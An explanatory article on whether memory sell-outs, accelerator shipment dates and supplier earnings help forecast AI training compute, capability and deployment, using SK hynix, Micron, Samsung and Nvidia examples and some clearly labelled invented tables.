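# Memory sell-outs, chip shipment dates and supplier earnings as leading indicators of AI progress

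## What is announced and what it is supposed to predict

A small number of companies make the hardware that AI systems run on, and they regularly announce how much they will make, ship and sell. In October 2026, for example, the South Korean memory maker SK hynix said that its output was "effectively sold out" through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). A reader may infer that customers have ordered a great deal of AI hardware, that developers will use it to train larger models, and that AI will therefore improve faster.

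That reasoning treats the sell-out as a leading indicator, meaning a figure known now that improves a forecast of something measured later, beyond what the past trend alone would allow. AI has improved quickly for years, so anyone can predict that it will go on improving. A statement about memory helps a forecaster only if it gives a reason to expect more or less improvement than the trend implies.

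### From components to released models

Accelerators are chips built to train and run AI models. Leading examples are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. They do huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel, and engineers measure their speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s).

The arithmetic takes place on the processor die, a piece of silicon that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes for nearly all designers. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the die store data and feed it to the die at high speed. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM and send it to TSMC, which joins dies and memory in a step called advanced packaging. TSMC's process for this, CoWoS, places the parts side by side on a thin layer of silicon with much denser wiring than conventional packaging allows.

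The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) grew from about half of the component cost of leading US-designed accelerators in early 2024 to about two thirds by the end of 2025. Newer designs carry more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 on the earlier H200.

Manufacturers can finish only as many accelerators as the scarcest input allows. If a quarter's supply of dies is enough for 100 accelerators, the packaging for 90 and the memory for 80, the industry makes 80. The scarcest input changes over time. Epoch AI identifies packaging as the main constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory since then, with the memory shortage likely to last through 2027. Processor dies limited output less, because AI chips took only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafer capacity and their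 designers could outbid phone and PC makers for more. That may change as new accelerators such as Nvidia's Rubin move to a more advanced manufacturing process. News about memory is therefore highly relevant to accelerator output now, but it was much less so two years ago and may become less so again.

Before a finished accelerator can run, it needs a data centre with networking switches, ordinary processors, storage, cooling, power delivery and a building, according to Epoch AI. A shortage of electricity can delay the whole installation. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that one accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and that chips stay in warehouses when the grid cannot supply them. Once the site is working, its user divides the computing power between training new models, running experiments and inference, which means running trained models to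 serve users or to do work inside the laboratory. The developer refines and tests a newly trained model before releasing it. Each of these steps takes a different amount of time.

Company announcements enter this chain at different points. A memory sell-out is a supplier's statement that it has committed its output for some period. That memory has yet to be built into accelerators. A shipment date is a designer's statement that a new accelerator will reach customers in a given quarter. It concerns finished chips, but the first shipments may be small. For example, Epoch AI noted that Nvidia had begun shipping Rubin but had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026.

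Earnings statements give amounts of money for the quarter just ended and often for the next. These amounts can overstate growth in hardware sales when prices rise. SK hynix (2026) reported revenue of 104.6 trillion won for the third quarter of 2026, up 328% in a year, and attributed the increase partly to rising prices, so the amount of memory it sold grew by less than 328%. Chip counts, on the other hand, can understate growth in computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the computing power of those shipments doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because the newer chips are faster. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, an accelerator from 2022 that serves as a common unit.

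### Three outcomes to forecast

"AI progress" can mean the size of training runs, the capability of the best models or the scale of deployment. Any of these can grow without the others. A company that uses all its new accelerators to serve existing customers expands deployment without training anything larger, and a better training method can raise capability on the same hardware.

Analysts measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of operations used, in FLOP (without the "per second"). When a developer does not publish the figure, they can estimate it as:

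training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds of training

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s at the precision often used for training. A training run on 100,000 of them for 100 days at 40% of peak speed would use about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, the largest run it knew of, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It also found that the training compute of frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

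Two of the four terms in that formula have nothing to do with chip supply. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to using more chips, 27% to better chips and 33% to training for longer. Suppliers don't announce how long their customers' training runs last. The largest runs have also grown faster than the total computing power sold each quarter, which has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Developers can manage this for a while by giving one run a larger share of their computing power, and during that time the size of the largest run depends on their choices as well as on deliveries.

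Capability is harder to define, and the two most useful measures approach it differently. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count, into one scale. Its method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. In its basic form the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is:

expected score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

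Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b is how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score one half. Fitting the equation to models' actual scores gives C_m, D_b and α_b together. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, stresses that the calculation uses no information about dates or compute. This makes the index convenient for testing chip announcements as predictors, because the method doesn't build in a relationship between compute and ECI scores.

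The time horizon, from the research organisation METR, is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve for the agent's chance of success as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. This is not a clean boundary, since on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

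Both measures have weaknesses that affect any test of a leading indicator. ECI scores for recent frontier models are uncertain by roughly three points either way, about as much as the frontier rises in a quarter. For time horizons, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly increases between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so doublings of the time horizon are not equal steps. METR also warned in May 2026 that its task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

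One can measure deployment by how much AI the installed hardware could serve or by how much people use. Serving capacity depends on memory and communication between chips as well as raw FLOP/s. Epoch AI found that capacity for serving AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Usage figures count people, requests or revenue. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the number of people using leading AI systems at 700 million or more a week. A count of users doesn't show how much each person uses them, and an agent working for hours needs far more computing power than a short chat.

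### Four tests of a leading indicator

An announcement must come early enough to be useful, and its timing should be measured from the day the figure becomes public, not from the period it describes. SK hynix published its July to September results in late October, after it had sold the memory they cover. Those results may still come early enough to help forecast capability, since accelerator makers have to package and install the memory before anyone can train on it. They are less useful for forecasting how many accelerators will ship, because they give less advance notice of shipments.

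The indicator must also vary. In October 2025 Asia Business Daily reported from SK hynix's earnings call that HBM had been sold out since 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the growth of new computing capacity slowed over that period, from about sixfold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. Because memory was sold out throughout, the sell-out alone could not have indicated the slowdown. Details that do change, such as the share of output under contract or the last year covered, are more likely to indicate such changes.

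Third, the figure must be reliable when first published, because that is the version a forecaster has to use. SK hynix's "effectively sold out", for instance, included demand still under discussion with customers, and its quarterly results were preliminary. The outcomes being forecast also change after publication. In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks, and in March it corrected an error in its curve-fitting. Epoch AI moved the ECI to a new statistical model in November. Anyone testing an indicator on past data should keep dated copies of both the indicator and the outcome, because later corrections can make an old forecast look better or worse than it was.

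Finally, adding the indicator has to make forecasts more accurate than extrapolation alone. The test compares the errors of two forecasts of the same outcome, one made from its past values and one from those values plus the indicator, on data that neither forecast used. Econometricians call a formal version of this a Granger test.

A leading indicator is useful if it warns of changes that extrapolating from past scores would miss. Extrapolation can be very accurate on its own. In Epoch AI's current ECI scores, the frontier rose from 136.6 with o1-mini in September 2024 to 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025. A straight line through those two points gives 162.4 for 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5. The match was partly luck, given the margin of error, but news about chips could hardly have improved the forecast. The same method failed badly for a slightly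 earlier period. A line from GPT-4 in March 2023 through Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 gives 133 for August 2025, about 17 points too low. Between June 2024 and August 2025, OpenAI had introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

### Why two rising series correlate

In many charts, chip sales and AI capability rise together, and the correlation between them is usually high. This is weak evidence that chip sales predict capability. The table illustrates this with an invented example, pairing each year's published chip supply figure with a capability score measured one year later.

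| Year of announcement | Chip supply | Rise from previous year | Capability score a year later | Rise from previous score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | | 100 | |
| 2 | 14 | 4 | 102 | 2 |
| 3 | 16 | 2 | 104 | 2 |
| 4 | 20 | 4 | 108 | 4 |
| 5 | 22 | 2 | 112 | 4 |

The correlation between supply and the later score is 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, but the correlation between their yearly rises is exactly zero. Supply rose by 4 twice, and the score then rose by 2 once and by 4 once. The same happened after the two supply rises of 2. The best guess for the next rise in the score is therefore its average, 3, whether or not the forecaster knows how much chip supply rose. The high correlation comes entirely from both columns going up. Any other growing quantity, such as the number of electric cars on the road, could have replaced chip supply with a similar result.

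The real figures have the same problem. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and the ECI frontier has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, both at a fairly steady rate. With compute on a logarithmic scale, both are close to straight lines, and two straight lines that rise over the same period always correlate almost perfectly. Only departures from the trend can show whether one helps to predict the other, and there have been few. The clearest one contradicts a simple chip-based forecast. Growth in new computing capacity slowed sharply after 2023, while capability growth sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, from the 6 points a year that Epoch AI finds for models without reasoning. Chips sold during the surge of 2023 may have contributed to that later progress, so this episode does not rule out a delayed link.

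## Reading a memory sell-out

When a memory maker says it has sold out, it may mean only its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or everything it makes. HBM is a type of DRAM, the working memory in nearly every computer. The same companies also make NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off. A maker may base the statement on signed contracts, agreed prices or ongoing talks.

The exact wording of a sell-out claim matters, and it varies between reports. *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (The Korea Times, 2025) reports that SK hynix called its 2026 memory "virtually sold out" in October 2025. *SK Hynix sells out DRAM, NAND, and HBM capacity into 2026* (Jacobs, 2025) quotes an SK hynix executive making the same claim without "virtually". Micron's wording is easier to check because the company publishes the text its executives read out, including the *Fiscal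 Q3 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024) and the equivalents for fiscal Q4 2025 (2025) and fiscal Q1 2026 (2025).

SK hynix announced its 2024 sell-out in an interview on its own website, which Clarke mentions in *Micron has also 'sold out' of HBM DRAMs for 2024* (2024). English readers depend on press accounts of earnings calls for most later statements by SK hynix and Samsung. These include The Korea Herald's *Samsung Electronics sets new sales record in Q3 on chip boom*, coverage by Asianet Newsable, and The Standard's *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening, keeps investors in suspense on returns* (2026). The Standard also covered Micron's latest results in *Micron's AI-fueled revenue forecast blows past estimates, backlog swells*. HBM3E and HBM4 in the table are the two most recent generations of HBM.

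| Date | Company | Products and period | Commitment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | SK hynix | HBM, 2024 | Sold out | Clarke |
| March 2024 | Micron | HBM, 2024 and 2025 | 2024 sold out, most of 2025 allocated | Clarke |
| June 2024 | Micron | HBM, 2024 and 2025 | Sold out, with prices contracted for most of 2025 | Micron |
| September 2025 | Micron | HBM, 2026 | Prices agreed for most HBM3E, HBM4 still under discussion | Micron |
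| October 2025 | SK hynix | HBM, other DRAM and NAND, 2026 | "Virtually sold out" | The Korea Times |
| October 2025 | Samsung | HBM, 2026 | Customer orders secured | The Korea Herald |
| December 2025 | Micron | HBM, 2026 | Price and volume agreed for the entire supply | Micron |
| April 2026 | SK hynix | HBM, at least the next three years | None; a forecast that demand will exceed supply | Asianet Newsable |
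| September 2026 | Micron | HBM, 2027 | Agreements for most of the output | The Standard |
| October 2026 | SK hynix | HBM and other DRAM, through 2029 | "Effectively sold out", including demand under discussion | Korea JoongAng Daily |
| October 2026 | Samsung | HBM, 2027 | Sold out | The Standard |

The statements that extend furthest into the future report the weakest commitments. Micron's December 2025 statement was the most definite, with both price and volume settled, but it covered only one year. SK hynix's April 2026 statement covered the next three years but reported no sales for them.

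### What "sold out through 2029" included

In October 2026 SK hynix counted both signed contracts and demand still under discussion. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that the company's long-term agreements (multi-year supply contracts) covered more than half of its total production capacity for 2027 and 2028. That figure does not cover 2029, the year in the headlines. The company had signed long-term agreements with 14 major customers, up from 10 a quarter earlier. It argued that the remaining demand reflected real purchasing plans and would very probably turn into orders.

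The commitment was firmer for HBM in 2027. The finance chief said SK hynix had settled that year's volumes and prices with its main customers, according to a Korean report of the call, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 사실상 완판"* (이, 2026). Much was still unsettled for later years and for ordinary DRAM.

The Tribune reported that SK hynix plans to keep long-term agreements at about their present share of capacity and leave the rest uncommitted so it can respond to changes in the market. The company could shift that capacity between customers, or between HBM and the ordinary memory in servers and phones. A forecaster therefore shouldn't treat everything "sold out" through 2029 as memory for accelerators.

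The Tribune also quoted SK hynix's head of HBM sales as saying that customers were asking for more than twice what the company could supply. If so, requests could fall by half and SK hynix would still sell out, so its sell-out statement would not change.

### Capacity and yield

Once a factory is full, more orders cannot raise its output. SK hynix's executives acknowledged this in October 2025, when they said that supply capacity was effectively determining growth, according to Park (2026), in *With this year's memory sold out, SK hynix moves ahead*. A simple formula for HBM output is:

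HBM stacks = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per stack

A wafer is the disc of silicon on which a factory makes many memory dies at once. Yield is the share of those dies that work and survive stacking. A stack of 12 dies holds 36 gigabytes, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024). The 288 gigabytes on an Nvidia B300 therefore take eight stacks, or 96 dies. If a maker puts 10,000 wafers a month into HBM and each wafer carries 500 dies, a yield of 60% gives it 3 million usable dies, enough for about 31,000 B300s. A yield of 75% gives it enough for about 39,000. The maker's output rises by a quarter when its yield improves from 60% to 75%, even though it is sold out both before and after.

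Memory makers can also change how many wafers they use for HBM. According to Micron, HBM3E needs about three times as many wafers as DDR5, the standard DRAM in servers and PCs, to produce the same number of bits. Micron expected the ratio to be higher for HBM4. A company that moves wafers from DDR5 to HBM makes more memory for accelerators but less memory overall.

Micron's total DRAM shipments, measured in bits, have both risen and fallen while its HBM was sold out, as it was in all four of the quarters described here. Shipments fell by a mid-single-digit percentage in the quarter Micron reported in June 2024. They rose by a low-teens percentage in the quarter reported in September 2025, and only slightly in the next quarter. In the quarter reported in June 2026, they rose by a low-single-digit percentage while prices rose by more than 60%, according to Micron's *MU Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026).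 These figures include ordinary DRAM, so they don't isolate HBM, but they show that a sell-out alone doesn't indicate how Micron's total shipments changed.

Longer sell-outs have not come with much faster expected growth either. In December 2025, Micron expected the industry's DRAM shipments to grow by around 20% in 2026. A year later, it expected supply to grow by a percentage in the low 20s in both 2027 and 2028, according to MarketBeat's *Micron Technology Sees Tighter Memory Supply Through 2028, Plans Buyback Restart*. Between those two forecasts, the final year covered by an SK hynix sell-out moved from 2026 to 2029.

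### Double ordering

During a shortage, buyers expect to receive only part of what they order, so they have a reason to order more than they need. They may also place the same order with two suppliers and plan to cancel one order, which is known as double ordering. Either way, suppliers receive orders for more memory than buyers need.

In an invented example, three buyers each need 100 HBM stacks a month, but the makers can supply only 240 in total and divide them in proportion to orders. Each buyer receives 80% of its order, so it raises the order to 125 in the hope of getting 100. Because all three do this, each still receives 80 stacks, and they all raise their orders again.

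| Stage | Each buyer needs | Each buyer orders | Total orders | Total supply | Each buyer receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders match needs | 100 | 100 | 300 | 240 | 80 |
| Buyers raise orders | 100 | 125 | 375 | 240 | 80 |
| Buyers raise them again | 100 | 156 | 468 | 240 | 80 |
| A new factory opens | 100 | 100 | 300 | 300 | 100 |

The makers sell everything they produce at every stage. Before the new factory opens, orders appear to be almost twice supply, although real needs exceed supply by only a quarter. Once supply catches up, buyers drop their excess orders and total orders fall by 36%, even though nobody needs less memory. If buyers have also built up stocks, orders will fall further, because buyers will order less than they use until the stocks run down.

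Buyers of HBM can split their orders among SK hynix, Samsung and Micron. All three have described demand beyond what they can make, but some of it may be the same need counted two or three times. The real shortfall could therefore be considerably smaller than SK hynix's factor of two implies, though it is hard to judge from outside by how much. Evidence of stockpiling is clearer. In June 2024 Micron reported that PC and smartphone makers had built extra inventories, partly because they expected prices to rise and supply to tighten.

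Memory orders can disappear quickly, as they did in the last bust. People bought large numbers of new electronics during the pandemic, and then their spending collapsed. Micron lost more than $5 billion in 2023 as a result, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Micron joins rivals pitching AI deals as cure for memory's boom-bust cycle*. In March 2024 Micron was still selling memory it had earlier written down, and it expected data-centre customers' stocks to return to normal by the middle of the year. The main cause of the bust was the fall in consumer spending, but stocks made it worse because customers who already had memory in storage could put off buying more. These accounts don't show how many of the lost orders had been duplicates.

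### Long-term agreements

Memory makers reply that customers cannot back out of purchases as easily this time. Micron's earlier customer agreements often lasted one year, and the company relied on forecasts to plan further ahead, according to MarketBeat. Its new agreements are take-or-pay contracts, which require the customer to buy a set volume or pay anyway. On its June 2026 earnings call, Micron said it had signed 16 of them, mostly running from 2026 to 2030 and covering roughly 20% of its DRAM volume over that period. The largest contracts generally set both a minimum and a maximum price. Customers had promised $22 billion in deposits and other financial commitments, which rose to $32 billion by the end of September, The Standard reported.

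The Korea Herald's *Samsung, SK hynix expand binding memory supply deals amid prolonged shortage* describes similar arrangements at the Korean companies. Samsung's contracts usually have an initial term of five years, which an annual review can extend by a year. Samsung wants these contracts to cover 60% to 70% of its capacity, and by the summer of 2026 it had received about a quarter of the agreed deposits. SK hynix's contracts also include deposits and purchase commitments, but their prices move with the market.

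Terms like these make double ordering expensive. Under a take-or-pay contract, a buyer in the example who ordered 156 stacks but needed only 100 would have to pay for the other 56. The terms also give memory makers a stronger reason to build factories. Contracted demand therefore deserves more weight in a forecast than demand still under discussion.

Opinions differ on how well the contracts would survive a downturn. The Spokesman-Review notes that memory makers' earlier long-term deals failed to smooth the cycle because buyers could easily switch suppliers. Ben Barringer, an analyst at the investment firm Quilter Cheviot, warned in the same newspaper that customers might renegotiate or abandon the new contracts if demand softened. Park Joon-young of Hanwha Investment & Securities told The Korea Herald that the contracts should hold, because a customer that walked away could face worse terms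 in the next shortage.

Fortune (2026) reported that customers who leave Micron's agreements do not get their money back. The $32 billion in commitments is roughly a fifth of the minimum future revenue under the contracts, which is about $150 billion. Losing that much should deter customers from leaving over a small change in plans. It might not stop a customer whose own AI revenue had collapsed, and Micron would then have to enforce the rest of the contract.

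The protection also weakens with time. Micron will return the deposits towards the latter half of the contracts, which begins in mid-2028 for most of them. It expects new capacity in Japan and a second factory in Idaho at about the same time. Customers will therefore have less money at stake just as memory becomes easier to find elsewhere.

### When memory limits accelerator output

Even a firm sell-out doesn't prove that memory is limiting accelerator production. Micron had sold all its HBM for 2024 and 2025 by June 2024, yet packaging was the main constraint in late 2024 and early 2025. A few more HBM stacks at that time would mostly have gone unused until TSMC had the capacity to package them.

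Epoch AI estimates that TSMC then expanded its CoWoS capacity from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a month at the end of 2025, and that the share taken by Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon fell from nearly all of it to roughly 80–85%. Over the same period, these companies turned to accelerators with more memory and used up nearly all the HBM available, even though US export limits had removed much of China's demand.

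Epoch AI estimates that over 2025 as a whole, the four designers used more than 90% of HBM and CoWoS packaging but only about 12% of advanced processor dies. It concludes that memory and packaging were the main bottlenecks. The high shares alone are weak evidence of scarcity. Hardly anyone else uses HBM or CoWoS, so AI companies would take most of the supply even in a glut.

Major customers reportedly offered to finance new production lines for SK hynix and to pay for the lithography machines that print circuits onto wafers, according to Epoch AI. These offers are more telling because customers would have had little reason to make them if the extra memory would only have sat waiting for packaging. Micron's president, Manish Bhatia, calls memory the chief constraint on AI, ahead of processor dies and power, in an interview reported by The Standard. Bhatia sells memory, so Epoch AI's separate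 finding is stronger evidence.

The component estimates are rough. Epoch AI works out the number of accelerators from revenue and average prices, and takes the size of the HBM market from Micron, which put it at $35 billion in 2025. The method still gives useful timings. Processor dies are made about 16 weeks before an accelerator ships and packaged about 8 weeks before. HBM has to arrive before packaging begins, so a change in HBM deliveries should affect accelerator shipments at least two months later, if memory is the scarcest input at the time.

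### More informative figures

New factories increase how much memory can be made, and companies revise their opening dates often enough for the revisions to be useful. In September 2025 Micron expected the first wafers from its new Idaho factory in the second half of 2027, but by December it expected them in mid-2027. SK hynix moved the opening of its first factory in Yongin forward by three months, to February 2027, according to Asianet Newsable. SK hynix's M15X plant should reach full use by mid-2027, at around 50,000 wafers a month, Park reports.

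Bhatia told Reuters, in the interview that The Standard carried, that a new factory needs a few quarters after its first wafers to have a meaningful effect on the market. A forecaster in December 2026 should therefore expect the Idaho factory to matter mainly in 2028. The wafer count is an upper limit for HBM, because the company can use some of those wafers for other memory.

Qualification affects supply sooner. Before an accelerator designer buys a supplier's HBM in volume, it tests whether the memory works reliably with its own chip, so a supplier may have plenty of HBM that one designer has approved and another has not. Micron began shipping HBM4 for Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in March 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). In June, Micron (2026) reported high-volume shipments for its lead customer but only qualification samples for several others. If one of those others approved the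 memory, Micron could sell HBM4 to more customers, and the newly supplied designer could build more accelerators if memory were its scarcest input.

A single supplier's volume can change quickly. The Korea Herald reported that Samsung's HBM sales grew by nearly 80% in one quarter of 2025, when its HBM3E had gone into mass production for all customers, including Nvidia. SK hynix had by then described its own HBM as sold out for more than two years, and that statement alone would not have revealed Samsung's growth.

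Yields can have as large an effect, but companies rarely publish them as numbers. SK hynix called its HBM4 yields "fairly stable" in October 2026, and Micron expects HBM4 to reach mature yields significantly faster than HBM3E did. Neither statement can go into the output formula, so checking shipment targets that depend on yield is more practical. SK hynix expects HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in both bits shipped and revenue in the last quarter of 2026, and its next results will show whether it did. A miss could mean that yields were poor, but it could also mean that a customer delayed using HBM4.

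Prepayments help with longer-range forecasts. Micron's customers raised their commitments from $22 billion to $32 billion in three months. Because they were putting up money, this showed more confidence in their need for memory than a request for extra volume would. The deposits also support factories that will add supply from 2027 onwards. If customers stopped signing such contracts or asked for smaller deposits, demand would probably be weakening. With orders at twice supply, this change could appear long before a memory maker had any unsold memory.

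## Reading an accelerator shipment date

Memory is one part of an accelerator, so forecasters also track when the finished product will ship. In February 2026, for example, Nvidia told investors that it would start production shipments of Rubin, its newest accelerator, in the second half of the year. To estimate computing power from that date, a forecaster needs to know what Nvidia counts as a shipment, how reliable such dates have been, and what customers would buy if Rubin came late.

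### What counts as shipping

Companies use "shipping" to mean several different events, which can be months apart. The table lists these events in their usual order, with the dates for Rubin. Nvidia sells Rubin mostly in the NVL72, a rack (a tall cabinet of servers) that links 72 accelerators.

| Event | Meaning | Date for Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | Customers receive early units to test | February 2026 |
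| Full production | Factories are making the product in quantity | January 2026, according to Nvidia |
| First production shipments | Units for normal use leave for customers | Quarter ended 25 October 2026 |
| Recognised revenue | The buyer has taken control and the seller books the sale | Same quarter, nearly $20 billion |
| Accepted racks | The customer has installed and tested whole racks | By November 2026 at the first cloud companies |
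| Volume | The product makes up most of the designer's accelerator sales | Not yet by October 2026 |

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, announced in January 2026 that Rubin was in full production, but the first samples went out only in late February, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers*. Samples usually come before full production. Processor dies go into an accelerator that ships about 16 weeks later, so a factory can be busy long before customers receive anything. In July, The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* still described Rubin as in full production and due to ship in the fall.

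Samples carry some information. Tom's Hardware took them as a near-certain sign that Nvidia had finalized Rubin's speed and power use. Customers and server makers could then prepare their software and equipment, using either single parts or complete racks. Even a large number of samples does not amount to a launch. Nvidia sent out 13,000 samples of Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, in one quarter of 2024.

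Revenue is stronger evidence, but the buyer may be a server maker that still has to build the rack, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips as delivered even if they are not yet running in a data centre. To estimate OpenAI's hardware, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows several months between when Nvidia sells the chips and when OpenAI uses them.

The final installation can be much quicker. Nvidia said hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies, put Rubin racks into production in about a month, half the time Blackwell racks took, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Hyperscalers have experience and buildings ready, so a smaller company may take longer. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reported that Rubin racks were running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and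 Oracle Cloud by November.

Shipments in a chip's first quarter can be tiny or very large. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped about 6,100 H100s in the third quarter of 2022, against 215,200 of the older A100. The H100 made up 3% of the two models' combined units and 8% of their computing power. Blackwell brought in $11 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, about 31% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Rubin brought in more money in its first quarter but a smaller share of data-centre revenue, just under a fifth. Nvidia called Rubin its fastest product ramp, which is true in dollars, but most of what Nvidia sold that quarter was older hardware.

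The H100 estimate also shows how hard it is to date a launch exactly. Nvidia's fiscal quarters don't match the calendar, and Epoch AI converts them by assuming sales ran at a constant rate within each quarter. That assumption is least accurate when a new generation has just launched, because sales start near zero and climb.

### Announced and actual dates

The next table compares promised dates with what happened for six recent products. The Nvidia dates before 2026 come from the company's announcements and earnings calls. For the two chips from other designers, Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) is the source for OpenAI's promised date and Google's November preview.

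| Product | Promise | What happened | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper (H100) | March 2022: available from the third quarter | First shipments in the quarter ended October 2022 | None, or a few weeks |
| Nvidia Blackwell | May 2024: production shipments in the quarter ending July 2024 | Production shipments in the quarter ended January 2025 | About six months |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra (B300) | March 2025: second half of 2025 | First systems delivered in July 2025 | None |
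| Nvidia Rubin | March 2025: second half of 2026 | Production shipments in the quarter ended October 2026 | None |
| Google TPU v7 (Ironwood) | April 2025: later in 2025 | Preview for cloud customers in November 2025 | None |
| OpenAI's first chip | October 2025: first deployment in the second half of 2026 | Shipping began in the quarter ended 2 August 2026 | None so far |

Five of the six products arrived roughly when promised and Blackwell was two quarters late, so neither the median slip of zero nor the average of about one month describes a typical delay well. A forecaster should plan for the announced date but allow for a real chance of a long delay. Six products are too few to estimate that chance.

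Whether a chip shipped on time can depend on which of the company's promises you check. When Nvidia introduced Blackwell in March 2024, it said only that products would be available later that year, and by that wording Blackwell was on time. In May, Huang gave investors a specific quarter, and Nvidia missed it. Vague promises are easier to keep, so a track record based on them will look better.

A product promised for a half-year window can also be delayed by several months and still ship within it. Anyone who took "the second half of 2026" to mean July would have expected Rubin's production shipments one to four months too early. The middle of the window is a safer guess than its start.

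A further difficulty is that a chip reported as shipping may not yet be in production. In June 2026 Broadcom, which helped design OpenAI's chip, said it had delivered silicon to OpenAI and was on track for production in late 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. Three months later CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported that the chip had started shipping, but it used the stronger phrase "production shipments" for Google's TPU 8i. OpenAI may therefore have received early units, and its first deployment could still come late.

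The average includes only products that went on sale, so it leaves out cancelled ones. Nvidia had planned a variant called Rubin CPX for the stage in which a model reads its prompt, and Tom's Hardware still listed it as part of the Rubin platform in February 2026. It was missing from Huang's presentation a month later, and Nvidia's Ian Buck then suggested that a similar product might come with the next generation, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap*.

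Products have usually reached volume one to three quarters after their first production shipments. Blackwell took one quarter to reach nearly 70% of Nvidia's data-centre computing revenue. Blackwell Ultra was similarly quick, making up about two thirds of all Blackwell revenue by the quarter ended October 2025. By January 2026, Blackwell Ultra accounted for most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 for less than 10%, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Hopper was slower. Epoch AI dates its launch to late 2022 and its main growth to 2023.

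### Faults in chips, packages and racks

Nvidia shipped its Blackwell chips late because too few of the first ones worked. It shipped only samples in the quarter that Huang had named for production shipments. In August 2024 Nvidia disclosed that it had changed the chip's mask, the patterned plate that prints circuits onto a wafer, to improve yield. Huang later said the design had worked but a flaw had kept yields low, and he said the flaw was Nvidia's fault.

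TSMC has to start new wafers after changing a mask, because the new mask can't repair existing chips. Even a quick correction therefore takes roughly four months. The two-quarter delay fits that timing.

A fault costs more the later it is found. A bad die found on the wafer wastes only a small piece of silicon. If the fault appears after packaging, the manufacturer may also lose the second processor die and eight stacks of scarce memory.

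The first 72-accelerator Blackwell racks had separate problems with overheating, leaks in their liquid cooling and faulty connections between chips, which server makers were still fixing in early 2025. By then, Nvidia had booked billions of dollars of Blackwell revenue. Epoch AI places Blackwell's main growth in early to mid-2025, well after the first production shipments.

Putting more accelerators in a rack makes it harder to get everything working at once. Suppose each accelerator, with its connections, has a 99% chance of passing the rack's first test, and that faults occur independently. The chance that all of them pass is:

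0.99^72 ≈ 48% for a rack of 72, and 0.99^144 ≈ 24% for a rack of 144

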